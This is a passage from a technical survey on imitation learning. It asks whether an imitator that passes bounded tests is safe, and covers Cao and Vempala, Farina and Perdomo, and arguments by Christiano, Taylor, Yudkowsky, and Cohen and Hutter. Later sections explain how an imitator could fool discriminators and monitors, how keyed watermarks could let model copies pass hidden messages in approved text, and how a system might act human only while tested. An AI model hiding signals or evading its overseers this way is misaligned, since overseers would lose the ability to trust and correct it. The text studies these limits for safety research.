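where $q$ is the old probability and $Z(s)$ makes the new ones sum to 1. If the rates above hold after every beginning, a stretch with a wrong sum has its weight multiplied by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$, and $Z$ is about 0.971. The model's error rate falls from 30% to 27.9%.

The average log loss on the demonstrator's stretches falls by $-\ln Z-0.1\times0.2$, or about 0.009 nats per stretch. In general the fall is at least $\alpha^2/2$, because $-\ln Z\ge1-Z$ and $e^{-\alpha}\le1-\alpha+\alpha^2/2$. The group contains at least $n/(2k)$ stretches, so the KL divergence over the whole document falls by at least

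$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{2k}=\frac{\alpha^2n}{4k}.$$

For a thousand-token document and the numbers above, that is 0.25 nats.

The model can be reweighted only a limited number of times. A model that gives every token the same probability starts with a divergence of at most $n\ln|\Sigma|$, where $n$ is the length of the document and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens. If each reweighting responds to a test with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, there can be at most $4k\ln|\Sigma|/\varepsilon^2$ reweightings, because $n$ cancels out. With two different tokens, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 2,772.

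#### Why nobody has to find the test

A designer who trains on log loss never does these reweightings and may not know which tests the model fails. Cao and Vempala's second idea, which they call self-boosting, shows that the designer doesn't need to do the reweightings or know the tests.

They use a schedule of model sizes in which each size has just enough room to add one reweighting to a model of the previous size. If a test in the class has an advantage $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ against the lowest-loss model of some size, the reweighted model fits within the next size and its loss is lower by at least $\alpha^2/(4k)$ per token. The best model of the next size must do at least as well. So if the lowest loss falls by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$ per token from one size to the next, the best model of the smaller size already passes every test in the class. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$,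 this threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

The designer then trains a model and a slightly larger one, and keeps the first if the larger model's loss is lower by less than the threshold. In the two-token example, the loss can fall by more than the threshold at most 2,772 times over the whole schedule. If the designer picks a starting step at random from a range of ten times that many steps, there is at least a 90% chance that two models are enough.

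The model that passes has size of order $k^2(\ell+k)/\varepsilon^4$, where $\ell$ is the size of the largest test. This is polynomial, but the constants are not small. In the same example, the schedule requires a network of between 130 billion and 16 trillion nodes to pass tests of up to 1,000 nodes.

### What the theorem requires

Cao and Vempala's models and tests are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry what they need from it in a fixed set of memory nodes. To reweight a stretch of text, the constructed network copies its memory, tries out a continuation on the copy, then returns to the original. Copying only the memory limits the model's growth, whereas copying the whole network would roughly double the model's size at every reweighting. The theorem does not cover transformers, which look back at the text itself and are the architecture of most current language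 models.

#### Running time

A small network can still run for a very long time. To find the probability of the next token under the new weights, the network has to go through every possible stretch of $k$ tokens, run the old model and the test on each, and add up the results. With two possible tokens and $k=10$, there are 1,024 stretches. The next reweighting does the same with the slower model, so the slowdowns multiply. The bound on running time is $(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$ times that of the tests. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about $10^{4000}$, ignoring constants.

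With the leakage simulation lemma, the imitator's size grew exponentially with the length of the action. Here the running time grows exponentially instead. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable in general, since a small test can check a factorization that no fast model is likely to find. For more orderly text, they expect that a model could often compute the sums without listing every continuation.

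Very long numbers in the network could hide a huge computation, so a second theorem limits the length of each number to a polynomial with a leading term of $k^3/\varepsilon^4$. In the running example, that is ten million bits per number, again ignoring constants.

#### Training to the minimum

The argument compares the lowest possible losses at two model sizes, but real training is not guaranteed to reach either. If training leaves the smaller model 0.01 nats per token above the minimum for its size, the same reasoning gives only $\alpha^2/40\le0.00025+0.01$, which allows an advantage of up to 0.64. Because the threshold is so low, a small failure of optimization makes the guarantee nearly worthless. A flat loss curve does not prove that the guarantee holds, because training may have got stuck at both sizes.

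The loss in the theorem is also the true average over the demonstrator's documents, not over a training set. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents a learner would need.

#### Ten tokens at a time

The guarantee covers the first $k$ tokens that the model writes after a prefix written by the demonstrator. It holds at any point in a document of any length, which is more than earlier results offered, but it does not cover tokens beyond the first $k$, such as the model's eleventh token when $k=10$.

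A hybrid argument cannot extend the guarantee from stretches of ten tokens to a 500-token reply made of fifty such stretches. At each step, the test would have to run the model to fill in the remaining stretches, and the guarantee does not cover such a test because the model is larger than any test in the class. The designer would have to set $k=500$ from the start, which lowers the threshold to 0.000005 nats per token and makes the bound on running time far worse.

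### Prediction without a fixed demonstrator

Cao and Vempala assume that all documents come from one unchanging distribution. But people change their habits, and they may write differently because they know a model is predicting them. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) make no assumption about how the data arise, so even an adversary who knows the method can choose the data.

In their setting, the learner predicts one outcome after another. In round $t$ it receives the situation $x_t$ and announces a distribution $\mu_t$ over possible outcomes, after which the real outcome $y_t$ appears. Let $\tilde y_t$ be an outcome drawn from $\mu_t$. For a test $f$, which may give any numerical score, the gap after $T$ rounds is

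$$\mathrm{Gap}_T(f)=\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t,\mu_t,y_t)\bigr]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t,\mu_t,\tilde y_t)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

The learner achieves online outcome indistinguishability if, for every test in the class, this gap grows more slowly than $T$ for any sequence of outcomes. The average score on the real record then approaches the average score on the simulated one. The outcomes may have no true distribution for $\mu_t$ to be close to, so the strict standard does not apply.

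Farina and Perdomo's algorithm keeps the gap within a constant times $\sqrt T$, where the constant depends on the test. No method can make the gap grow more slowly, because chance alone would produce a gap of about that order even if the outcomes came from the announced distributions. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50.

#### Correcting past errors

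The method builds on defensive forecasting, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005. The learner keeps a record of its past errors and chooses each prediction so that no outcome can make the record much worse. It does this without trying to work out what the demonstrator will do next.

The simplest case has a single test, which counts how often a colleague says "yes". The learner keeps a tally of the real "yes" answers minus the probabilities it gave to "yes". Its first prediction is 0.5. After that, it predicts "yes" with certainty when the tally is positive and "no" with certainty when the tally is negative. If the first answer is "yes", the tally is 0.5, so the next prediction is "yes". If the colleague then says "no", the tally drops to −0.5 and the next prediction is "no". The learner therefore repeats the colleague's last answer, and the tally never gets further from zero than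 0.5.

This learner passes its test perfectly but is a poor model of the colleague. The test of whether the outcome matches the prediction exposes this learner, as it did the overconfident hospital program. If the colleague says "yes" independently 75% of the time, real answers match the prediction only 62.5% of the time after the first round, while simulated ones always match.

Farina and Perdomo's algorithm passes tests that take the predictions as input. It keeps a tally for every test in a single vector, whose length after round $t$ is $Z_t$. In each round it chooses its prediction so that, for every possible outcome, the new error does not on average point in the same direction as the errors so far. Then $Z_t^2\le Z_{t-1}^2+c$ for some constant $c$, so $Z_T\le\sqrt{cT}$.

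Since the tests may depend on the prediction, the direction to avoid changes with the prediction. Finding a single prediction that works is intractable in general, because it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. But the learner can choose at random among several predictions, and recent algorithms find a suitable mixture for round $t$ in time that grows polynomially with the number of possible outcomes and only logarithmically with $t$.

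#### A million tokens

For text, the situation is the sequence of tokens so far and the outcome is the next one. Farina and Perdomo suggest taking a transformer that no longer changes and using the vector of numbers it computes from the text as features. A test then assigns each possible next token a score that is a weighted sum of these features. For every such test, they prove that the average gap per token is at most

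$$4\,\|h\|\sqrt{G/T},$$

where $\|h\|$ is the overall size of the test's weights and $G$ is the largest squared length of a feature vector. If both are 1, the average gap is at most 0.04 after 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million. The size of the vocabulary does not appear in the bound. Tests that draw a sharp line between similar passages need larger weights, and with $\|h\|=25$ the bound after a million tokens is 0.1.

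The tests must come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions built from a measure of similarity between situations. Such a class can be infinite, and the algorithm never has to list its members. It can include all weighted sums of chosen features, polynomials, and decision trees of a fixed depth, but not every program within a computing budget. Richer classes can require many more rounds. For trees of depth $r$ over $n$ yes-or-no features, the bound contains a factor of $n^r$. With 100 features and depth 3, that factor is a million, and the bound guarantees an average gap below 0.1 only after about $10^{14}$ rounds, even if all other factors are 1.

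Another example shows how simple predictions can be and still pass a restricted class of tests. The task is to predict rainfall in all 50 US states, and the tests can depend on the average in each state and on how pairs of states vary together. If a storm that reaches Massachusetts usually reaches Rhode Island too, the predictions have to reflect that. Yet each predicted distribution needs at most 101 possible rainfall patterns for the whole country. Real rainfall would almost never match one of them exactly, so a test with access to the list could distinguish real rainfall from predicted rainfall with an advantage close to 1.

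### What the two results promise about a trained model

Cao and Vempala's theorem concerns language models that are trained on a large corpus and then generate text without further training. It gives a reason to expect that training on single tokens will also remove faults that show up only over several tokens, provided a small test could detect them. But no company can use the theorem to certify a model, because real models have a different architecture from the one it assumes, the true minimum of the loss is unknown, and the running time it permits is impractically long.

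Farina and Perdomo's guarantee needs none of those assumptions, and their algorithm is fast enough to run. However, the guarantee applies to a predictor that learns the real next token after every prediction, such as a program that suggests the next word while a person types. A model that writes by itself receives no real tokens, so it can't correct its tallies. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole record. If the writer's habits change after a million tokens, a thousand bad predictions in a row would move that average by only about 0.001.

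Their tests apply to one token at a time. A designer could treat ten tokens as a single outcome, but the running time is polynomial in the number of outcomes, which would be about $10^{47}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000.

In the online setting, the imitator that tosses coins instead of unscrambling the string would pass any simple test of single bits, because each bit follows a beginning that the demonstrator wrote. But Cao and Vempala's guarantee with $k=200$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ rules this imitator out, because a small test can scramble its finished answer and compare the result with the string it was given. A model can meet that guarantee only if it runs long enough to find the original string.

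## The argument that an imitator nobody can tell from a human is safe

If an imitator passes every test in a class, it can be only slightly more likely than the demonstrator to do anything that one of those tests recognises. Several people have built a case for the safety of imitation on this fact, which takes one line to prove. Let $B$ be a harmful event, and suppose some test $T$ in the class outputs 1 exactly when $B$ happens. Then

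$$\Pr_{\text{imitator}}[B]=\Pr_{\text{imitator}}[T=1]\le\Pr_{\text{demonstrator}}[T=1]+\varepsilon=\Pr_{\text{demonstrator}}[B]+\varepsilon.$$

This event lemma covers only events that a test can detect, while the strict standard gives the same inequality for every event. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the earlier limit of 11 flawed programs in 10,000 therefore holds only if one of the tests can detect the flaw.

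Cao and Vempala describe a version of the argument for language models. Their test outputs 0 on every passage that could have come from the demonstrator and 1 on passages that break some rule. Since the demonstrator never breaks the rule, the test's advantage is the rate at which the model breaks it, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test misses a fraction $m$ of the imitator's harmful acts and raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator causes harm with probability $p$ and the imitator with probability $q$, then $(1-m)\,q\le p+f+\varepsilon$, so

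$$q\le\frac{p+f+\varepsilon}{1-m}.$$

With $p=0$ and $f=\varepsilon=0.001$, a test that misses half of the harmful acts keeps $q$ below 0.4%, while one that misses 99% of them allows $q$ to reach 20%. The bound depends on the miss rate for the imitator's own harmful acts, and a reviewer who catches most human mistakes may do much worse on those.

### From events to rewards

Harm often comes in degrees, so a designer may care more about a score than about whether a single event occurs. The lemma extends to scores between 0 and 1, because a test can output 1 with probability equal to the score. The test's advantage is then the gap between the imitator's average score and the demonstrator's. An imitator that passes all such tests for a class of scores has nearly the same average as the demonstrator on each of them, so the designer doesn't need to know which score in the class is the right one.

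Researchers who teach robots by demonstration reached this idea on their own. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that competent drivers cannot write down how they trade off speed, following distance and other aims. They assumed that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, with weights $w$ whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Write $\mu_E$ for the expected feature totals when the expert drives, and $\mu$ for those of the imitator. If the two are within a distance $\varepsilon$, then for every such $w$ the rewards differ by

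$$|w\cdot\mu-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu-\mu_E\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a driver spends 60% of the time in the middle lane and 2% too close to the car in front, while the imitator's figures are 55% and 3%. The distance between the two pairs of figures is about 0.051, so the average rewards of the driver and the imitator differ by at most that much under any allowed weighting of these two features.

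To find such an imitator, Abbeel and Ng alternate between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. The second uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that scores best under those weights. Once the margin falls to $\varepsilon$, some random mixture of the policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's feature totals. The weights may differ greatly from the driver's real preferences. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the imitator's loss grows in proportion to the largest error in that approximation. A feature list that omits pedestrians could make that error very large.

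Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the goal for a class $\mathcal{C}$ of cost functions as

$$\min_\pi\,\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c],$$

where $\pi$ is the imitator's policy and $\pi_E$ the expert's. The costs act as tests, and the imitator tries to keep the largest gap small. They point out that if $\mathcal{C}$ is too narrow, a policy can do as well as the expert on every cost in it without behaving like the expert at all. Their own method lets the test be any function in theory and a small neural network in practice. In simulation, two earlier methods with fixed features taught a four-legged robot to move worse than random actions would. The learned network almost always brought the imitator to at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder movement tasks.

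Over a long run, the guarantee also depends on whether the imitator is tested in situations it reaches itself or only in those the demonstrator reached. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider runs of $T$ steps with a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. Suppose training compares complete runs of the imitator and the demonstrator, with rewards halved to lie between −½ and ½. If the average gap per step is at most $\varepsilon$ for every reward function in the class, the total gap on the original scale is at most $2T\varepsilon$. For 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 2 points out of a possible 1,000. If training compares the two only in situations that the demonstrator reached, the gap can grow with $T^2$, because one mistake may lead the imitator into a situation for which it has seen no demonstration.

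Matching the demonstrator's rewards can be far easier than matching the demonstrator's distribution of answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme case in which every answer to every question counts as correct, so any learner earns full reward without seeing any demonstrations. But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to copy the demonstrator's choice of answers.

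The same approach works for language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes models trained on demonstrations from GPT-5.1, against a discriminator that is given only eight features of a reply: its length, the shares of five topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. These features, their squares and their pairwise products make 44 numbers. The discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of all 44 match those of the demonstrations.

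A small model trained by ordinary imitation on 4,000 demonstrations beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training against the discriminator raised this to 85.8%. The researchers keep refitting the discriminator because a model can learn to exploit a fixed one by changing the length of its replies. They acknowledge that the method cannot recover behaviour that the features do not expose. For example, if the demonstrator never invents citations but the scoring model cannot detect invented ones, the method won't stop the imitator from inventing them.

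### A discriminator as capable as the imitator

A designer who picks features by hand has to foresee which properties matter. In a comment on David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor considered a discriminator that learns what to look for. Krueger worried that a system trained to imitate human decisions would become an optimizer itself.

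Taylor's argument starts from a human who is corrigible, which roughly means willing to let others correct or stop them. If the imitator were not corrigible, its actions would differ from the human's, and the discriminator could tell the two apart. In one example, the human could take over the AI lab by force but never does. Even a simple discriminator could judge that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either, so an imitator that reached for weapons would fail the test.

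Subtler plans may not show in the actions, so Taylor wanted the discriminator to have access to the imitator's internal states as well. Detecting a harmful plan there, and recognizing that the human would not make it, should be no harder than coming up with the plan, and the discriminator is at least as capable as the imitator. Generative adversarial networks are close to this arrangement, but their discriminators get only outputs, so they cannot tell, for instance, whether an imitator is using real random bits or pseudorandom ones.

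The argument depends largely on the discriminator's access to the imitator's internals. A programmer can plant a vulnerability that is provably hard to find in the finished code, so a discriminator that reads only the code may miss it even if it is as capable as the programmer. A discriminator that watches the programmer plant the vulnerability has a much better chance of catching it, if it can interpret what it sees. Taylor also granted that somebody would have to show that the discriminator's judgement stays reliable in new situations.

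### A human who works in an imitable way

A capable discriminator is a problem when the imitator cannot do everything the human can. It will recognise the block-stacking robot by its slowness whether or not the robot succeeds, so training the robot to fool it does not reward success. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human adapt by taking ten seconds to stack the blocks, as the robot does.

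Christiano sets this up as a game with three players:

- The **human** always completes the task and, subject to that, tries to pass for the imitator.
- The **imitator** knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for the human.
- The **evaluator**, another AI system, looks at both outputs and guesses which is which.

Christiano assumes that the game reaches an equilibrium in which one player is stuck. If the evaluator is stuck, the imitator has learned the task. This follows from the event lemma, with failure at the task as the event. The human never fails and the evaluator can recognise failure, so an imitator that the evaluator cannot tell from the human must almost always succeed.

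The game can teach a task if the evaluator cannot learn a rule that sorts the ways of doing it into "human" and "imitator" so that neither player can manage any of the ways on the other's side. This condition can exclude tasks both players can do. If the human can only walk and the imitator can only crawl, the imitator will not learn to cross a room, even though both are able to cross it.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, compares the game with Abbeel and Ng's method, where a linear classifier plays the evaluator and the expert never adapts. Suppose the task is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the imitator cannot. The evaluator may learn that whoever collects a star is human. An imitator trained to satisfy this rule will try to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. In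 Christiano's version, the human sees the rule and stops collecting stars, so the evaluator has to find another difference. This requires the evaluator's rules to be simple enough for the human to understand, or at least to learn by trial and error.

The human is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an evaluator that can recognise a catastrophe would treat one as evidence that the imitator was acting. The imitator therefore has an incentive to avoid catastrophes, and a designer can also block any action that the evaluator attributes to the imitator. Only the human is trying to bring about any result in the world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

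Playing every round in full would take too much human labour, so Christiano suggests occasional checks. Most of the imitator's actions go ahead unchecked, but now and then the system pauses before acting, and the human writes an alternative without seeing the imitator's choice. If the evaluator then correctly picks out the imitator's action, it gains a point and the imitator loses one. If it guesses wrong, the imitator gains the point. The imitator picks every action as if a check would follow. An imitator trained this way can do only what the human can do, and Christiano hopes to extend what the human can do by providing AI assistants.

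### Acts that no human has committed

Cohen and Hutter, who had both worked on the imitator that asks for help, make a simpler argument about extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). The argument does not require an evaluator of any particular design. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor copy of any person, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator will probably copy people well, so it will probably neither take control nor let humanity die out.

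In the lemma's terms, $p$ is close to zero and the test is trivial. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts that imitation will lead to extinction must carefully justify every step. They then answer six arguments for this prediction, including Krueger's.

One of the six comes from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. A system that imitates text might treat its situation as part of a story about a superintelligence, and continue the story by taking over the world. People write such stories, so $p$ is not small for the event "describes a takeover". But a human author does not know how to take over the real world, so the story will not contain a plan that works. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator of the author will not write one either.

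Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that learn only to imitate. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and train to be as competent as possible, without burdening imitators. Most commercial language models fall somewhere between the two because their training adds reinforcement learning to imitation.

### Replacing people one at a time

The forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* applies the argument to the whole world. It assumes a strong form of the Turing test, in which every human has a machine counterpart whose outputs no detector can tell from that human's. The detector may combine people and computers, up to a total of $10^{30}$ operations. It compares many copies of the person with many copies of the machine over, say, a year of life, starting from ordinary states such as being sleepy, distracted or slightly tipsy.

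Suppose the people who run the world are replaced with their machine copies one at a time, starting with heads of government. If a replacement detectably changed the course of events, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the machine from the person. By assumption no such detector exists, so events would turn out the same even with every person replaced. This is the hybrid argument with people in place of samples. However, tiny differences could add up over billions of replacements.

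The post calls an AI system friendly if it produces the same distribution of outcomes as human government would. Under a second definition, the system must do as well, by some chosen measure of value, as the best possible team of up to ten billion humans. The same replacement argument applies to both definitions.

A budget of $10^{30}$ operations, spread over eight billion people for a year, comes to about four trillion operations per person per second. One common estimate for a human brain is $10^{15}$ operations per second, some 250 times as many, so by that estimate the rest of the world is too large to count as an allowed detector. The post's author concedes that a detector the size of the world is overkill and expects that a local one around each person would work about as well, though the proof would be less tidy.

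The assumption is also only that accurate copies exist. The author supports it by arguing that a brain computes some function, which another machine could compute too. One reader put the chance of an AI system ever passing the strong test below 1%, unless an existing superintelligence helps.

### What every version assumes

In each version, the event lemma supports a claim about safety only if the demonstrator is safe, an allowed test can detect the harm, and the tests cover the situations in which people will use the imitator.

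| Version | Why the demonstrator is safe | What recognises the harm | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | The human is corrigible | A discriminator as capable as the imitator that sees its internal states | Training situations, and new ones if its judgement carries over |
| Christiano, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* | The human avoids catastrophe | An evaluator that can tell success from failure | Any decision that a check might reach |
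| Cohen and Hutter | No human has taken control, and few would accept extinction | Almost any observer | Wherever the imitator copies people well |
| *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* | The outcome is no worse than under human government | Any detector within $10^{30}$ operations | About a year of ordinary life |

Nobody has taken control of humanity, but this is weaker evidence for a safe demonstrator than it may seem, because nobody has had the means, and an imitator might run faster than a person and in many copies. Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction holds up better, because it concerns what people want. A language model's demonstrator is everyone who wrote the training text, including some fraudsters, rather than one carefully chosen person. Under the strong Turing test, the copies would also reproduce the faults of human institutions. When a reader raised dictatorship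 and corruption, the post's author replied that doing as well as a world without AI would already be an achievement.

Whether a test can detect a harm depends on the data it examines. Anyone watching the whole world could recognise a takeover, but a test applied to one message at a time would have to detect it from a single message, and the email that orders the first server may look like any other order. Cohen and Hutter's claim that a takeover would be easy to tell from human behaviour is most convincing for a completed takeover, whereas training compares an imitator with people one small action at a time.

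Both probabilities in the lemma refer to the same source of situations. If the tests draw on office correspondence and the imitator then runs a power station, the lemma does not apply. Several readers of the Turing test post objected that a system might act like a human only during the test. The author answered that such a system fails by definition, because the criterion covers every circumstance. Read that way, the assumption is strong enough for the proof, but no test that ends before deployment can establish it.

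## The argument that passing bounded tests can leave dangerous differences

The event lemma does not bound the probability of a harmful event that no allowed test can detect. The imitator may cause such an event every time even if the demonstrator never does. Suppose two imitators both pass every allowed test with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, and only one of them does some undetected harm. No allowed test separates the two by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the test results give a designer almost no basis for choosing between them. More data does not help if the tests stay the same. For example, counting heads over any number of samples does not show whether an imitator reports the first coin toss or the last.

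### The Rubik's Cube program

Christiano has proposed building capable systems out of imitators. Many copies of a weak imitator work together on a task too hard for one copy, a new imitator learns to do what the group did, and the cycle repeats. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how safe this scheme remains when the imitation isn't exact, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018).

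Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and see whether it works, but it might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. Verifying that a program does what someone asked for is much easier than verifying that it does nothing else. An exact imitation of a human programmer would avoid this problem, because its programs would have only the properties that the human's programs have.

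When imitation is inexact, the kind of error matters. Yudkowsky thought that a copy of Christiano identical except for being five IQ points less intelligent would still be quite safe. But if the imitator's outputs are only numerically close to the human's, a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes. And if the only assurance is that a human can't tell the imitator from a human, there is "no guarantee of non-Y for any Y a human can't detect", where Y is a harmful side effect.

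Yudkowsky added that imitating a skill exactly takes more ability than the skill itself. It is harder to build a Go program that a scholar can't tell apart from the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that would beat Shusaku. By this reasoning, a machine that passes a strong Turing test is probably more intelligent than the people testing it, and so better able to hide something from them.

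In replies included in the same text, Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the problem and that nobody can count on achieving it. He planned to give a smarter overseer insight into the imitator's reasoning, so that the overseer could detect harmful side effects, and to look for the situations where the imitator is most likely to do harm. Both agreed that an imitator that merely fools people could still differ from the demonstrator in dangerous ways, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to fix this.

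### A small generator that fools large discriminators

The transmitting program is hypothetical, but *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about undetectable differences. It concerns generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random seeds into samples and a discriminator serves as the test. Many researchers had assumed that a generator must have learned the target distribution if no discriminator can beat it.

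Chen and colleagues measured the generator's error by the Wasserstein distance,

$$W(P,Q)=\sup_f\,\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\bigr\},$$

where $f$ ranges over functions that change by at most 1 when their input moves by 1. This equals the smallest average distance that one would have to move samples from $Q$ to turn them into samples from $P$. Unlike statistical distance, it stays small if every sample is off by a tiny amount.

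The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. In these, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is, so a very small network can compute it. Under this assumption, for a broad class of targets, there is a generator of polynomial size and constant depth with two properties:

- No discriminator network of polynomial size and depth has more than a negligible advantage against it, provided the discriminator's output does not change too sharply with its input.
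- Its Wasserstein distance from the target is at least a fixed constant, which does not shrink as the networks grow.

The targets include distributions that another small network could produce perfectly. The discriminators may be far larger and deeper than the generator, so giving the tests more computing power than the imitator has does not remove the problem.

The distance is large because the generator has too few seeds, as with the imitator that stretched 100 coin tosses into 200. An $m$-bit seed can produce at most $2^m$ points, and in the simplest version of the proof, a varied target is far from any collection of that size.

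Chen and colleagues also tested a generator that turned 50 random bits into 200, computing each output bit from five of the input bits. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, to tell these outputs from 200 independent random bits, and none learned to do so. Yet a counting argument shows that at least 99.8% of all 200-bit strings differ in more than 40 places from every string the generator can produce.

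With a seed that short, a feasible test does exist. A computer that tries a trillion seeds per second can go through all $2^{50}$ in about 19 minutes and recognise every output of the generator. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training failed to find a good test, which is a weaker result than the theorem. But it may be the more practical warning for anyone who relies on trained discriminators.

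#### How secure the assumption is

Many cryptographers believe that local pseudorandom generators exist, and Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot break the leading candidate. But local generators have a smaller security margin than ordinary ones. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) reports that some attacks take less than exponential time, and that one family of candidates fails if it stretches $n$ bits to $n^{2.01}$. The rule in the experiment belongs to that family, but it stretched 50 bits only to about $50^{1.35}$. Neither finding contradicts the assumption, which requires only some polynomial stretch and security against polynomial-time tests.

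Chen and colleagues also show that avoiding assumptions would be hard. If someone proved, without assumptions, that an explicit generator with a modest stretch fools all constant-depth discriminators whose size is slightly more than proportional to the output length, the proof would also settle a question about circuits that had been open for decades when they wrote. So even when an imitator passes every test in a fairly small class, people may be unable to prove that it does.

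They concede that their theorem concerns a specially built generator, and that ordinary training is quite unlikely to produce one like it. The theorem establishes that a large difference can remain even when a generator passes every efficient test, but not how often this happens.

### A signal that only the key holder can read

Watermarking AI-generated text deliberately introduces an undetectable difference. A developer may want to recognise text its model wrote without making the text worse. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, showed how to do this with a secret key. No efficient observer without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even by asking it many questions and basing each one on the earlier answers. Someone who has the key can quickly recognise any passage the marked model generated using enough random choices. Text written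 without using the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist.

Here is a simplified version. Suppose a text contains 140 places where the model chooses between two equally likely synonyms.

1. The model makes the first 100 choices at random.
2. It feeds those choices and the key into a pseudorandom function, which returns 40 bits.
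3. It uses these bits to make the last 40 choices.
4. To check a text, the key holder repeats the second step and compares the result with the last 40 choices.

All 40 choices match in a marked text, but in an unmarked text this happens with probability $2^{-40}$, about once in a trillion texts. To anyone without the key, the last 40 choices look like coin tosses, and the first 100 will practically never repeat between texts. The method also works when the choices aren't equally likely. If the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.75, the function can supply a number between 0 and 1, and the model outputs "yes" when the number is below 0.75. "Yes" then appears as often as before, but the key holder can check whether the words match the numbers.

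Here the original model is the demonstrator and the marked model is the imitator. A text carries the mark with probability one in a trillion under the demonstrator and 1 under the imitator, but no efficient test can detect the change without the key. The strict standard would exclude the marked model. Once the key is fixed, the marked model can produce only $2^{100}$ of the $2^{140}$ possible texts, so its statistical distance from the original is $1-2^{-40}$.

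A watermark is harmless, but the proof would apply equally to a harmful signal. Two copies of a model that shared a key could pass messages to each other in text that people read and approved. The definition of an undetectable watermark closely resembles an older definition of secure steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones. None of this shows that ordinary training would lead the copies to have a key and use it. Christ and colleagues also mention a comparable cryptographic result about hidden behaviour in trained neural networks.

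The room for such a signal depends on how random the text appears. If a model always answers "Paris" to some question, adding a signal would change the answer, and a test could detect the change. Overseers can therefore leave less room for a signal by asking for short answers with only one correct form. This works less well when nobody can efficiently compute the correct form. An imitator of the clerk who decrypts bytes could replace its random guesses with a keyed signal, and no efficient test without the keys would detect it.

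### Harm that becomes visible later

Chen and colleagues themselves raise the obvious reply, that an undetectable difference cannot matter. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the generator's output from the target, the output should be good enough for people and for every later application, since those presumably run in polynomial time too. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, similarly argues that an undetectable watermark cannot lower text quality by any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently, because the measure could then be used to detect the watermark.

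This reply also applies to future effects. Suppose a fast program could take an action as input, simulate its consequences, and check whether anyone is harmed. That program would itself be a test, so an imitator that passed every fast test could not cause the harm much more often than the demonstrator. An imitator that passes can therefore cause a later harm much more often only if the tests lack the information or the computing power needed to predict it.

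An overseer may approve an action $x$ and learn something relevant, $z$, only later. Computational indistinguishability limits the advantage of every efficient test $T(x)$, but not that of a test $T(x,z)$. If a developer publishes the watermark key after a year, then $z$ is the key, and a trivial test finds the mark in every text that readers had taken for unmarked. In a harmful version, $z$ might be the moment when someone who knows about a hidden flaw exploits it.

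Sometimes all the information is available, but working out the consequences takes too long. Suppose an imitator copies a grandmaster, and a club player has one minute to approve each move. In one game out of twenty, the imitator plays a move that lets its opponent force checkmate thirty moves later, which the grandmaster would never do. The club player can't see this in a minute, although even a beginner can recognize the checkmate when it happens.

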